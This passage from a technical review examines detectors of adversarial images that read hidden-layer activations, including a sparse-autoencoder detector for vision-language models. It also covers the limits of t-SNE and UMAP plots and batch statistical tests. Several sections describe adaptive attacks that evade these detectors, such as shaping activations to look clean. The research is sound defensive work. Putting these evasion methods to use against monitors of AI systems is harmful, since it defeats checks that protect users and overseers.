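Their own detector shows that the hidden layers did contain the information. VoteAlign reads CLIP's activations after the fourth, eighth and twelfth blocks, and was trained on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. It averages the scores of three small classifiers and raises an alarm only if a fourth, linear classifier also flags the image. It caught at least 99.48% of the images from each of the five attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 clean photographs. The GeoDetect adaptation was trained on 256 pairs, but extra training data do not explain VoteAlign's lead, because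 VoteAlign missed about ten of 3,066 attacked images when it was trained on the same number.

A detector trained on examples of attacks can pick up signs that a detector of general strangeness often misses. The layer-wise autoencoders showed the same pattern, but the false positive rate here is much stricter. Wan and Yang trained VoteAlign on PGD alone, and it also worked on the other attacks they tried, although all the attacks had the same perturbation limit and targeted only the classifier.

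### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods treat a hidden representation as a point in space. Another approach is to ask which features it contains. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the observation that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions $v_i$ then can't all be perpendicular, and reading off the strength of feature $j$ picks up some of the others:

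$$v_j^Th = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^Tv_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is the true strength of feature $i$ and each $v_i$ has length 1. On natural inputs most strengths are zero, so the unwanted sum stays small. An attacker can make it large by activating features in combinations that natural data never produce.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small networks that had to pass information about many classes through a narrow layer. The perturbations that the PGD attack found were almost parallel to those predicted from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had two units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

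If attacks work this way, the list of active features might reveal them better than the position of $h$. Suppose three features in a plane point along $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Activating the first two at a strength of 0.71 gives the same vector as activating the third at a strength of 1. If natural inputs often contain the third feature but never the first two together, an attack that activates the first two produces an abnormal combination of features but a normal vector, so it can't be detected by measuring distances in the plane.

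A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover the features. Unlike the autoencoders described so far, it has a code much longer than its input and can use only a few entries of that code at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to build SAEgis, an attack detector for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The paper uses Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model that splits each image into patches and represents each patch as a vector, or token. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which 64 may be active for any token.

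Its reconstruction error was useless for detection, with negligible differences between clean and attacked images. SAEgis uses the code instead:

1. Run clean and attacked images through the model and score each feature on each image by its peak strength, multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the number of tokens where it is active.
2. Keep the 256 features whose average score rises most under attack.
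3. For a new image, count how many of these features are active per token, on average.
4. Flag the image if the count exceeds the level that 98% of held-out clean images stay below.

The attacks are all designed to make the model describe a different picture from the one it was given. When the test images resembled those used to choose the features, SAEgis was no better than a simple method that compares an image's ordinary activations with the clean and attacked averages. SAEgis did better when the subject matter changed. In one test, both detectors learned from medical images and were then tested on everyday photographs, using the average of three layers. Both caught at least 99% of attacked photographs, but the simple method also flagged about 95% of clean ones, compared with about 10% for SAEgis.

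SAEgis could fail in the same way when it used a single layer. In a test that went from everyday photographs to medical images, it wrongly flagged about 41% of clean medical images because they activated so many of the suspicious features. Its threshold limits false alarms only when new images resemble the clean images used to set it.

SAEgis caught only 35% of photographs altered by a newer attack when its features were chosen on an older attack and read from the layer that passes image information to the language model. It caught 91% with features from the first block of the image encoder, and 99% with the average over three layers. The paper suggests that different attacks share fine texture, which early layers respond to, but change the overall meaning of the image in different ways. Wójcik and colleagues found nearly the reverse in their classifiers, where the strongest attacks became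 visible only in the last layers. The newer attacks tested on SAEgis are built to transfer between models and may leave coarser traces in the pixels than DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner, so probably no single layer is the best one to monitor.

The SAEgis experiments are small, with 100 clean and 100 attacked test images per dataset and a threshold set using another 100. The target false positive rate of 2% is twenty times the rate Wan and Yang used, and none of the attacks tried to keep the activations of the 256 features low. Testing such an attack matters because a sparse autoencoder can also be misled about which features are present. In the example with three directions, it would represent the attacked input with one active feature instead of the true two, and the input would pass as normal.

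## How far can a two-dimensional plot be trusted?

Papers about attacks often use t-SNE or UMAP to make scatter plots of hidden representations. *AdvSerial* (2026), for example, studies a texture that hides pedestrians from a roadside camera's detection network. It plots the network's features for 525 clean and 525 attacked images, using PCA followed by t-SNE. The two groups partly overlap but are offset from each other, and the paper concludes that the attack shifts the features in a consistent direction. That may well be true, but the plot can't show it, because t-SNE does not preserve directions or distances.

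### How t-SNE and UMAP place points

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-SNE as a way to give each data point a place on a two- or three-dimensional map without crowding the points together in the centre. The method tries to keep neighbours together:

1. For each point $x_i$, give every other point $x_j$ a share of its neighbourhood, which falls quickly with distance:
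$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$
2. Choose the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours. This number is called the perplexity and is often 30.
3. Combine the two directions into one affinity per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of points.
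4. Put a dot $y_i$ on the plane for each point and compute affinities $q_{ij}$ between the dots. These are proportional to $1/(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)$ and add up to 1 over all pairs.
5. Move the dots to reduce the KL divergence $\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

Step 2 removes most of the information about scale. It gives points in sparse regions a larger $\sigma_i$ than points in dense ones, so a loose cluster and a tight one can look alike in the plot. Step 5 heavily penalises placing close neighbours far apart, but it is much less sensitive to the distance between two unrelated points, because their $p_{ij}$ is almost zero.

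UMAP, from *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018), starts by linking each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The link from $x_i$ to a neighbour $x_j$ at distance $d_{ij}$ has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\ d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and $\sigma_i$ makes the weights add up to $\log_2 k$. UMAP then merges the weights for the two directions of each link and arranges the dots as if the links were springs. Linked dots attract each other, and randomly chosen pairs repel each other.

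Subtracting $\rho_i$ gives the link to the nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away that neighbour is. For example, if $k = 3$ and a point has neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. A point with neighbours at distances 100, 101 and 102 has exactly the same weights.

### What the distances mean

PCA partly preserves distances because it is a linear projection. Two dots in a PCA plot with unscaled axes are never further apart than the original points:

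$$\|P_m^Tx_i - P_m^Tx_j\|_2 \leq \|x_i-x_j\|_2.$$

A wide gap in the plot is therefore real, but a narrow one may leave out a large difference in the dropped components. Adding the same perturbation to every image moves every dot by the same amount in the same direction, so a PCA plot could show a consistent shift like the one *AdvSerial* describes, as long as some of the shift lies along the plotted components.

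t-SNE and UMAP offer neither guarantee. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, warn that the distance between two clusters in such a plot doesn't indicate the distance between them in the data. They compared six methods on four datasets. t-SNE was the best at keeping each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances, best reflected the original distances.

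Two-dimensional plots can be especially misleading about points that belong between clusters. De Bodt and colleagues note that in plots of human genomes, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. Similarly, an attacked image that lies halfway between the cats and the dogs in a hidden layer could appear inside a cluster, which would hide the in-between position that made it suspicious.

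The choice of method can also change how suspicious the points look. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) used t-SNE and UMAP to plot features of images from CIFAR-10 and other datasets. More of the images from other datasets appeared close to the CIFAR-10 clusters with UMAP than with t-SNE. The paper suggests that these images may be hard to detect, but UMAP's stronger attraction between neighbours could also have pulled them closer.

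### Steinberg and Munro's test

Steinberg and Munro tested how well such plots reflect what an attack does to the network's prediction. They projected the 512 numbers from the next-to-last layer of their CIFAR-10 network to two dimensions, for the 9,276 clean images and their attacked versions. For each attacked image, they found the nearest clean dot and checked whether that dot's class matched the label the network gave the attacked image. The share of matches is the POP-2 score, short for "preserving output predictions" in two dimensions.

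The table gives average scores over 100 random seeds. Parametric UMAP trains a neural network to place the points.

| Projection | Fitted to | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP | Clean and attacked | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Parametric UMAP | Clean and attacked | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| t-SNE | Clean and attacked | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| PCA | Clean and attacked | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
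| Parametric UMAP | Clean only | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| PCA | Clean only | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| UMAP | Clean only | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The score measures agreement with the network's prediction, not how easily attacked images can be detected. If the network mistakes an attacked aeroplane for a ship and its dot lands among the clean ships, that counts as a success. But without colours marking the attacked images, a viewer couldn't tell that dot from a clean ship. UMAP's score of 0.99 for BIM means that nearly every attacked image was closest to a clean image of the class the network predicted, which is where an attacker would want it. The score also doesn't depend on the distance to that clean image, so attacked images could get the same score if they formed a conspicuous ring around the ships.

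The FGSM scores include the 17.2% of images that the network still classified correctly after the attack. Such an image can count as a success simply because it stayed among its own class. If no FGSM image had moved and the classes were cleanly separated, the score would have been about 0.17.

PCA's low scores are also hard to interpret because two components may not be enough to separate ten classes. In that case, even clean images would often have a nearest neighbour from another class. Computing the same score for clean images would show how much of the disagreement comes from the attack.

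Steinberg and Munro suspect that their score does not suit the Carlini–Wagner attack. In a plot from parametric UMAP fitted only to clean images, aeroplane images altered by this attack were concentrated just outside the aeroplane cluster, and a noticeable number lay in a region with few clean images. FGSM and BIM images did not gather in that region. So the attack with the lowest score produced the images that looked most out of place in the plot. This makes sense because the attack usually stops near the boundary between two classes.

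### Joint fits and clean-only fits

Fitting the projection only to clean images barely changed PCA's scores and slightly lowered those of parametric UMAP, but ordinary UMAP's score for FGSM fell from 0.86 to 0.16. PCA and parametric UMAP learn a formula that applies to any new image. Ordinary UMAP only positions the points it was given, so it needs an extra procedure to add new ones. *FloDR* (2026) describes one that finds the 15 training points nearest to the new point and pulls its dot towards theirs while the rest of the map stays fixed.

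That procedure should have worked well here, because if an attacked image's nearest neighbours in the hidden layer belong to the predicted class, it should place the image's dot among them. Parametric UMAP did well with the same clean data, so the data evidently contained enough information. Ordinary UMAP's low scores probably reflect how the software placed new points more than anything about the attacks. Its clean-only scores also varied more between random seeds than those of any other method.

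A map fitted only to clean images can fail to distinguish adversarial ones. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio (2019) applied t-SNE to a network's activations on MNIST. Natural and adversarial images formed separate clusters when the map was learned from both, but not when it was learned from natural images alone.

When t-SNE is fitted to clean and attacked images together, the attacked images can be one another's neighbours. If an attack leaves a similar trace in hundreds of images, t-SNE pulls their dots together and away from the clean ones. When t-SNE is fitted only to clean images, each attacked image added afterwards has only clean neighbours, so its dot lands among theirs. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) reports a related effect, in which duplicating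 outliers changed the cluster structure of a t-SNE plot.

A defender facing an unknown attack has no images from that attack to include in the fit. Adding the incoming images doesn't solve this if attacks are rare. When only five images in a plot are attacked, each has at most four attacked neighbours, and with a perplexity of 30 the rest of its neighbourhood must be clean images.

Crecchi and colleagues got round this by training on one attack to detect others. Their detector learns maps from natural images and Carlini–Wagner examples at several layers, estimates the density of natural images on each map, and looks for unusual patterns across the layers. They report that the maps also separated FGSM, BIM and PGD images from natural ones. Under these three attacks, average accuracy stayed above 80% on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10, counting a detected attack as correct. This is encouraging, but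 all four attacks use the network's gradients, and Crecchi and colleagues left attackers who know about the detector to future work.

They also interpret the separation as evidence that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. This evidence is weak, because t-SNE also separates ones from sevens, and both are natural images. A separate cluster shows that its members resemble one another, and an attack could produce that resemblance on or off the manifold.

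UMAP's standard function for adding new points gives no measure of how well the original data support their positions, even when it places them well. *MEDAL* (2026) makes this criticism and adds an autoencoder, using its reconstruction error as a warning. In tests on macaque retina cells, the error rose for cells unlike those in the reference data. For attacked images, such a warning would have the same weaknesses as any other detector based on reconstruction error.

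### Clear clusters from nearly equal distances

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a t-SNE plot with clear clusters can also come from data with almost none. They measure clustering with the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

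$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the dataset's score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when a point is about as far from its own cluster as from the next.

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset and any fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity but only $\epsilon$ times the silhouette score. A possible plot is any arrangement of dots on which the optimisation could converge. One plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

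The proof relies on the fact that adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance doesn't change the affinities. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$, then

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\;e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}.$$

Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE problem unchanged, because the constant cancels. But it makes the clusters much weaker in relative terms. Suppose points are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart across clusters, which gives a silhouette score of 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.44, and the score falls to 0.04.

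We can build such a dataset by giving each point a new coordinate of its own, set to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and zero for all others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds exactly $C$ to their squared distance. Independent noise in many dimensions has roughly the same effect, so what the theorem describes can happen in real data.

Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor for a dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The distances between the impostor's points were nearly equal, yet its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's. UMAP's plots of the two datasets showed the same clusters in different positions, so UMAP does not have the exact invariance.

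The theorem has limits. An impostor for $n$ points may need up to $n-1$ dimensions, so an exact impostor for thousands of images may not fit into a hidden layer with 512 units. Reducing the data with PCA before running t-SNE, as is common, also breaks the exact invariance, although Bergam and colleagues still found similar plots from datasets with very different silhouette scores. The impostor keeps the order of every point's neighbours, so t-SNE is exaggerating a pattern that already exists in the data.

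Clean and adversarial images can be easy to separate even when the distances between their representations differ only slightly. Suppose clean representations are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 512 directions, and an attack shifts them all by the same vector of length 10. Two images from the same group are about 32 apart and two from different groups about 33.5, so the silhouette score is only about 0.05. Yet along the direction of the attack, the groups' averages are ten standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them would misclassify fewer than one image in a million.

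A joint t-SNE plot of these images would probably show two clusters, because nearly all of an image's closest neighbours come from its own group. The clusters would correctly indicate that the groups differ, but the width of the gap would not show how far the attack moved the images. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that the invariance may be useful because it can filter out noise in high-dimensional data. To measure how well the groups separate, we would have to test a classifier on new images in the original 512 dimensions.

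### When t-SNE hides clusters

t-SNE can also fail to show groups that are present. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, give five real datasets whose affinities $p_{ij}$ have a clear cluster structure but whose t-SNE plots look like a single ball or a diamond full of small fragments. On the three smallest datasets, they tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and two better optimisation methods. These often reduced the KL divergence further but still did not reveal the main clusters. Another method produced much clearer clusters even though its arrangement had a higher divergence, so the problem lies in what t-SNE minimises. A plot in which attacked and clean images mix is therefore not good evidence that their representations are the same.

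A single added point can have a similar effect. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added one point at the average of the data, the clusters disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, the points are far from one another but much closer to the average, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of them. It took up a large share of each neighbourhood, leaving less for the other members of the same cluster. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed. UMAP was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single point, though several such points could distort its clusters too.

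Small changes to many points can alter a t-SNE plot even more. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE produced very different plots. They prove that any two possible t-SNE plots with the same number of points can come from datasets whose distances are almost identical. Distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so a t-SNE plot of attacked images could look very different from a plot of the clean images even if the attack hardly changed the distances.

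### Outliers that don't look like outliers

An attacked image might lie far from all clean images, as many did in CLIP's image embeddings, but Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't show extreme outliers. They measure how isolated a point is by the width of the widest empty strip that separates it from all the others, divided by the diameter of the rest of the data (or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1). This ratio can be arbitrarily large in the original data, but in any t-SNE plot with many points it is at most about 3.27, and in their experiments it rarely exceeded 0.2.

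The limit comes from step 2 of the method. An outlier's neighbourhood shares $p_{j|i}$ add up to 1 even if its nearest neighbour is a million units away, so its affinities $p_{ij}$ add up to at least $1/(2n)$. But on the plane, a dot's affinities $q_{ij}$ shrink towards zero as it moves away from the others. If the outlier's dot is too far out, its $q_{ij}$ are too small to match its $p_{ij}$, and the optimisation pulls it back.

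Bergam and colleagues illustrate the problem with 5,050 records of financial activity, of which 50 were fraudulent. The frauds were outliers in the original 30 dimensions. PCA kept most of them apart from the other records, but t-SNE mixed them in. PCA can separate outliers only if they stand out along the plotted components.

The theorem does not cover UMAP, but UMAP often hides outliers too, because it always links a point to its nearest neighbour at full weight. *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) applied UMAP to two-dimensional data with two clusters and two obvious outliers. UMAP moved the outliers into the clusters, even though it had no dimensions to remove. In Bergam and colleagues' experiments, t-SNE often placed outliers at the edge of a cluster, while UMAP tended to place them further in.

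But UMAP doesn't always hide unusual points. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) used UMAP to plot hidden states of the language model LLaMa, and in some plots a few distant outliers squeezed almost everything else into a small clump. Many plots fitted to 100,000 points had no such outliers, while plots fitted to 500,000 nearly always had them. In one case, outliers that UMAP placed almost on top of one another had little in common in the original data. Whether an unusual point stands out in a UMAP plot can therefore depend on which other points the fit includes.

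### A limit on every two-dimensional plot

A better plotting method could avoid some of these problems, but not all. Suppose we draw a point on a plane with each of its neighbours less than 1 cm away. To show that these neighbours are not neighbours of one another, we have to draw them at least 1 cm apart. At most five can meet both conditions, because a sixth would have to be less than 1 cm from one of the others. In high dimensions, a point can have hundreds of neighbours that are not neighbours of one another, as the point at the average of the two clusters did.

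Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove a general version of this in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. They represent a dataset as a graph that links every pair of neighbours. A plot preserves the graph at level $\alpha$ if, for some distance $r$, all neighbours are less than $r$ apart in the plot and all other pairs are at least $\alpha r$ apart. At $\alpha = 1$, we could recover every link from the plot, but at lower values the distances between neighbours may overlap with those between other pairs.

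They prove that, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 2 and at least 82 points, all but a tiny fraction of the possible graphs on $n$ points need at least

$$\frac{\ln n - 2\ln 2}{2\ln(8/\alpha)}$$

dimensions. The fraction of exceptions is at most $2^{-n/5}$. The result applies to curved spaces and other unusual geometries as well as flat ones, so it uses a general definition of dimension, by which the plane has dimension 3. The required dimension grows with the number of points, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for typical graphs of every size.

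The bound grows slowly. For 10,000 points and $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives only 1.9 dimensions, and it doesn't rule out the plane until there are about a million points. Ordinary flat space is much more restrictive. Snoeck and colleagues prove that most graphs need at least $n/15 - 1/4$ dimensions there when $\alpha = 1$, or about 666 for 10,000 points.

A typical graph in these results links about half of all pairs, whereas a plot of images is usually built from only a few dozen neighbours of each image. Snoeck and colleagues therefore also study graphs in which every point has the same number of neighbours, $k$. Most of these graphs still need more dimensions as $n$ grows, and for fixed $k$ the number grows almost as fast as $\ln n$. But in flat space, a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2\ln n$ is enough to recover every link, so the figure of 666 does not apply to these graphs.

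Clusters help if every pair within a cluster is linked and we allow some overlap between the distances for linked and unlinked pairs. The lower bound then depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of points, so a plot can show ten classes as ten groups, as Steinberg and Munro's UMAP plots do. If we require a clear gap between the two sets of distances ($\alpha > 1$), the bound grows with the number of points again, however distinct the clusters are.

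Snoeck and colleagues stress that their results concern local neighbourhoods, not how clusters are arranged overall. The results also require the plot to get every pair right, and what fraction of neighbourhoods a plot could preserve remains an open question in the paper. Real images are not random graphs, and if they lie near a manifold, their neighbourhoods may be easier to draw. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a particular plot of attacked images is wrong.

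We can check a plot by counting how many of each point's nearest neighbours in the original data are still its nearest neighbours in the plot. De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting a count like this when an argument relies heavily on a plot. For adversarial examples, it would help to report the count separately for the attacked images, because a plot can place thousands of clean images well and still misplace the few attacked ones.

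## Does detection survive an attacker who knows about it?

On CIFAR-10, an attack that wasn't designed to evade detection defeated the density detector that Carlini and Wagner tested, because 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher estimated density than their originals. For those pairs, any threshold that flags the adversarial image also flags the original. The detector estimates density in a hidden layer, so the result doesn't mean that the adversarial images were more probable as photographs.

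On MNIST, the same detector did catch ordinary attacks. An attacker who knew about it could still evade it, but the average L2 norm of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, a size at which people begin to notice the change. As with MagNet, the attacker didn't need the exact detector. The attack worked just as well in a test where the defender used 95% of the training images and the attacker had the other 5%.

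### What a failed attack proves

Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors they examined. The table shows how much larger the perturbations had to be to evade four of them. The informed attacker, who knew the detector's parameters, fooled the classifier and the detector at the same time on nearly every image.

| What the detector uses | Data | Ordinary attacks detected | Average L2 norm, no detector | Average L2 norm, informed attacker |
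|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| A second network that sees the pixels | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| A second network that sees an inner layer | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Changes in the prediction when random units are off | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Changes in the prediction when random units are off | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

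The detectors that rely on a second network added almost no protection. Carlini and Wagner were not surprised, because an attacker who can fool one network can probably fool two. Switching off random units (dropout) worked best, because the attacker had to find a perturbation that fools many versions of the network at once. On CIFAR-10 this made the perturbation about five times as long, although people still could not see it.

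The dropout detector also shows that a weak attack can make a detector look fairly robust. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They worked out why, redesigned the attack, and then succeeded 98% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel's PCA detector had also resisted its designers' own attempts to evade it.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) report in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that only a handful of the hundreds of proposed defences against adversarial examples have lived up to their claims. They blame weak attacks, which often fail to find adversarial examples that exist, and propose a test for identifying such attacks. One successful attack is enough to show that a given detector can be evaded, but a detector may survive an attack only because the attack was weak.

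### Medical images

Detectors can separate attacked medical images from clean ones almost perfectly when the attacker isn't trying to evade detection. In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) used 3,663 photographs of the back of the eye and 5,863 chest X-rays. One network checked the eye photographs for diabetic eye disease, and another checked the X-rays for pneumonia. The attacks changed no pixel by more than 1/256 of its range. In a t-SNE plot of the pneumonia network's next-to-last layer, the attacked images sat apart from the clean ones, and five detectors based on the hidden layers separated the two groups with AUCs of at least 99%.

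This is partly because these networks have only two labels. If the logit of label $c$ is $w_c^Th$, the quickest way to raise the logit of the wrong label $t$ over that of the true label $y$ is always to move $h$ along $w_t - w_y$. Every step of an iterative attack pushes in this direction, so extra steps move the representation further along the same line. In the earlier example with cats around (4, 0) and dogs around (0, 4), the line from the cats passes through the centre of the dogs. An attack that continues to (−2, 6) ends more than five standard deviations past that centre.

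*Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to networks with more labels. In these networks, the attack keeps pushing in the same direction only on units that favour the target label over all others, which may help explain why attacks on ordinary photographs stand out less.

Medical networks' activations are also easier to change. In the 2020 paper, Yao and colleagues used perturbations of the same size to raise the average activation of a late layer as much as they could. The average rose from 0.38 to 2.05 for the eye photographs, but only from 0.19 to 0.26 for CIFAR-10.

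An attacker can use this freedom to hide. Yao and colleagues modified the attack so that it aimed both to produce a wrong diagnosis and to favour, at every layer, activations common among clean images of the target class. In the t-SNE plot, the attacked X-rays then appeared among the clean ones. The attack still changed the diagnosis for 99.5% of the eye photographs and 90.9% of the X-rays. The table gives the detectors' AUCs.

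| Detector | Eye, ordinary attack | Eye, hiding attack | X-ray, ordinary attack | X-ray, hiding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.6% | 6.4% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Kernel density | 99.0% | 74.2% | 100% | 73.1% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.8% | 78.3% | 100% | 48.6% |
| Support vector machine trained on attacks | 99.5% | 28.6% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Neural network trained on attacks | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 31.8% |

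An AUC of 0% means that practically every attacked X-ray was closer to the centre of the clean data than every clean X-ray was, so distance from the centre still separates the two groups. The attack moved the images too far inward. Like the uniformly grey image, the centre has the highest density, but in many dimensions real samples hardly ever fall there. If the whitened clean representations form a bell-shaped cloud in 2,000 dimensions, their distances from the centre are about 44.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so an image at a distance of 40 is suspiciously close.

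In the t-SNE plot, the attacked X-rays blended in with the clean ones, but their distance from the centre still separated them almost perfectly, because they now lay closer to it than the clean ones did. A detector that flagged images for being either too close to the centre or too far from it could have caught them. On the eye photographs, reversing the distance score would give an AUC of 93.6%. But an attacker who knew about the new test could aim for an ordinary distance instead of a small one, and Yao and colleagues did not test this. Reversing the score would also help much less with kernel density or the neural network, whose AUCs on the eye photographs are closer to 50%.

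Using several detectors at once does not solve the problem either. An attack aimed only at the density score reduced that score's AUC on the eye photographs to 51.6%, but left the Mahalanobis distance at 86.5% and the neural network at 95.0%. But the hiding attack weakened all five detectors at once. It also worked for an attacker who knew the diagnostic network's design but not its parameters. With a limit of 4/256, the Mahalanobis AUC on the eye photographs was 9.1%, though the hiding attack changed fewer diagnoses than the ordinary attack (68.2% against 83.2%).

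These results are worse for the defender than GeoDetect's, where an adaptive attack reduced the nearest-neighbour score to chance on two of four models. Yet the Mahalanobis distance remains popular. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on it to detect adversarial examples, machine-written text, watermarks and false statements by language models. The framework treats a larger distance as a sign that something is wrong, the same assumption that the hiding attack exploited.

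### Does it help to pool images?

A defender who sees many attacked images can look for a pattern across them. In the second version of the toy example, the attack shifted each of 100 small coordinates by 0.37 standard deviations, so testing one coordinate of one input gave an AUC of only 60%. If we average that coordinate over 100 attacked inputs with label +1, the noise shrinks tenfold and the shift becomes 3.7 standard deviations of the average.

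Whether pooling inputs works also depends on what we compare. The attack pushes the coordinates down for +1 inputs and up for −1 inputs, so the average over an even mix of the two does not move. However, each coordinate's variance rises by 13%. The sum of the squared coordinates rises by about one standard deviation for a single input, and its average over ten inputs rises by about three of its own standard deviations.

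A two-sample test makes the comparison formal. The defender has a reference set $X$ of clean images and a batch $Y$ of new ones, and asks whether both come from the same distribution:

1. Choose a statistic $T(X, Y)$ that tends to be larger when the two sets differ more, and compute it.
2. Mix all the images together, deal them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this many times.
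3. Raise an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

If the new images are clean and come from the same distribution as the reference set, the original split is statistically no different from any other shuffle, so the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The test's power is the share of attacked batches it flags.

The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two images are, and compares the similarity within each set to the similarity between them:

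$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

For a suitable kernel, this is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in theory the test will detect any difference, given enough images. But Carlini and Wagner found that it missed their ordinary attack with 100 MNIST images, and even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples. The two distributions could still differ in ways that this test would need more images to detect.

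#### Better statistics

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) made such modifications in *USAD*. They argue that MMD responds mainly to a shift in the average, whereas attacks often change how widely the features spread and how stable they are. Their test combines two statistics computed on the features from the classifier's next-to-last layer $f$.

The variance discrepancy compares the overall spread of the two sets. For a distribution $P$, the spread is

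$$V_P = \mathbb{E}[k(f(x),f(x))] - \mathbb{E}[k(f(x),f(x'))],$$

which is small if the images have similar features. The statistic is the squared difference between the spread of the reference set and that of the batch. The other statistic adds random noise to each image several times, records how the features vary in response, and compares these patterns of variation between the sets. USAD weights the two according to how much they overlap on clean data and then runs the shuffling test.

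The main experiments used PGD with an L∞ limit of 4/255 to attack a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the power for batches containing only attacked images, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. The adaptive attacker tries to fool the classifier while keeping the statistic in question low.

| Statistic | Attacker | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on features | Unaware | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.832 |
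| Variance discrepancy | Unaware | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Variance discrepancy | Adaptive | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.614 |
| Response to noise | Unaware | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| Response to noise | Adaptive | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.768 | 0.914 |
| USAD | Unaware | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | Adaptive | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

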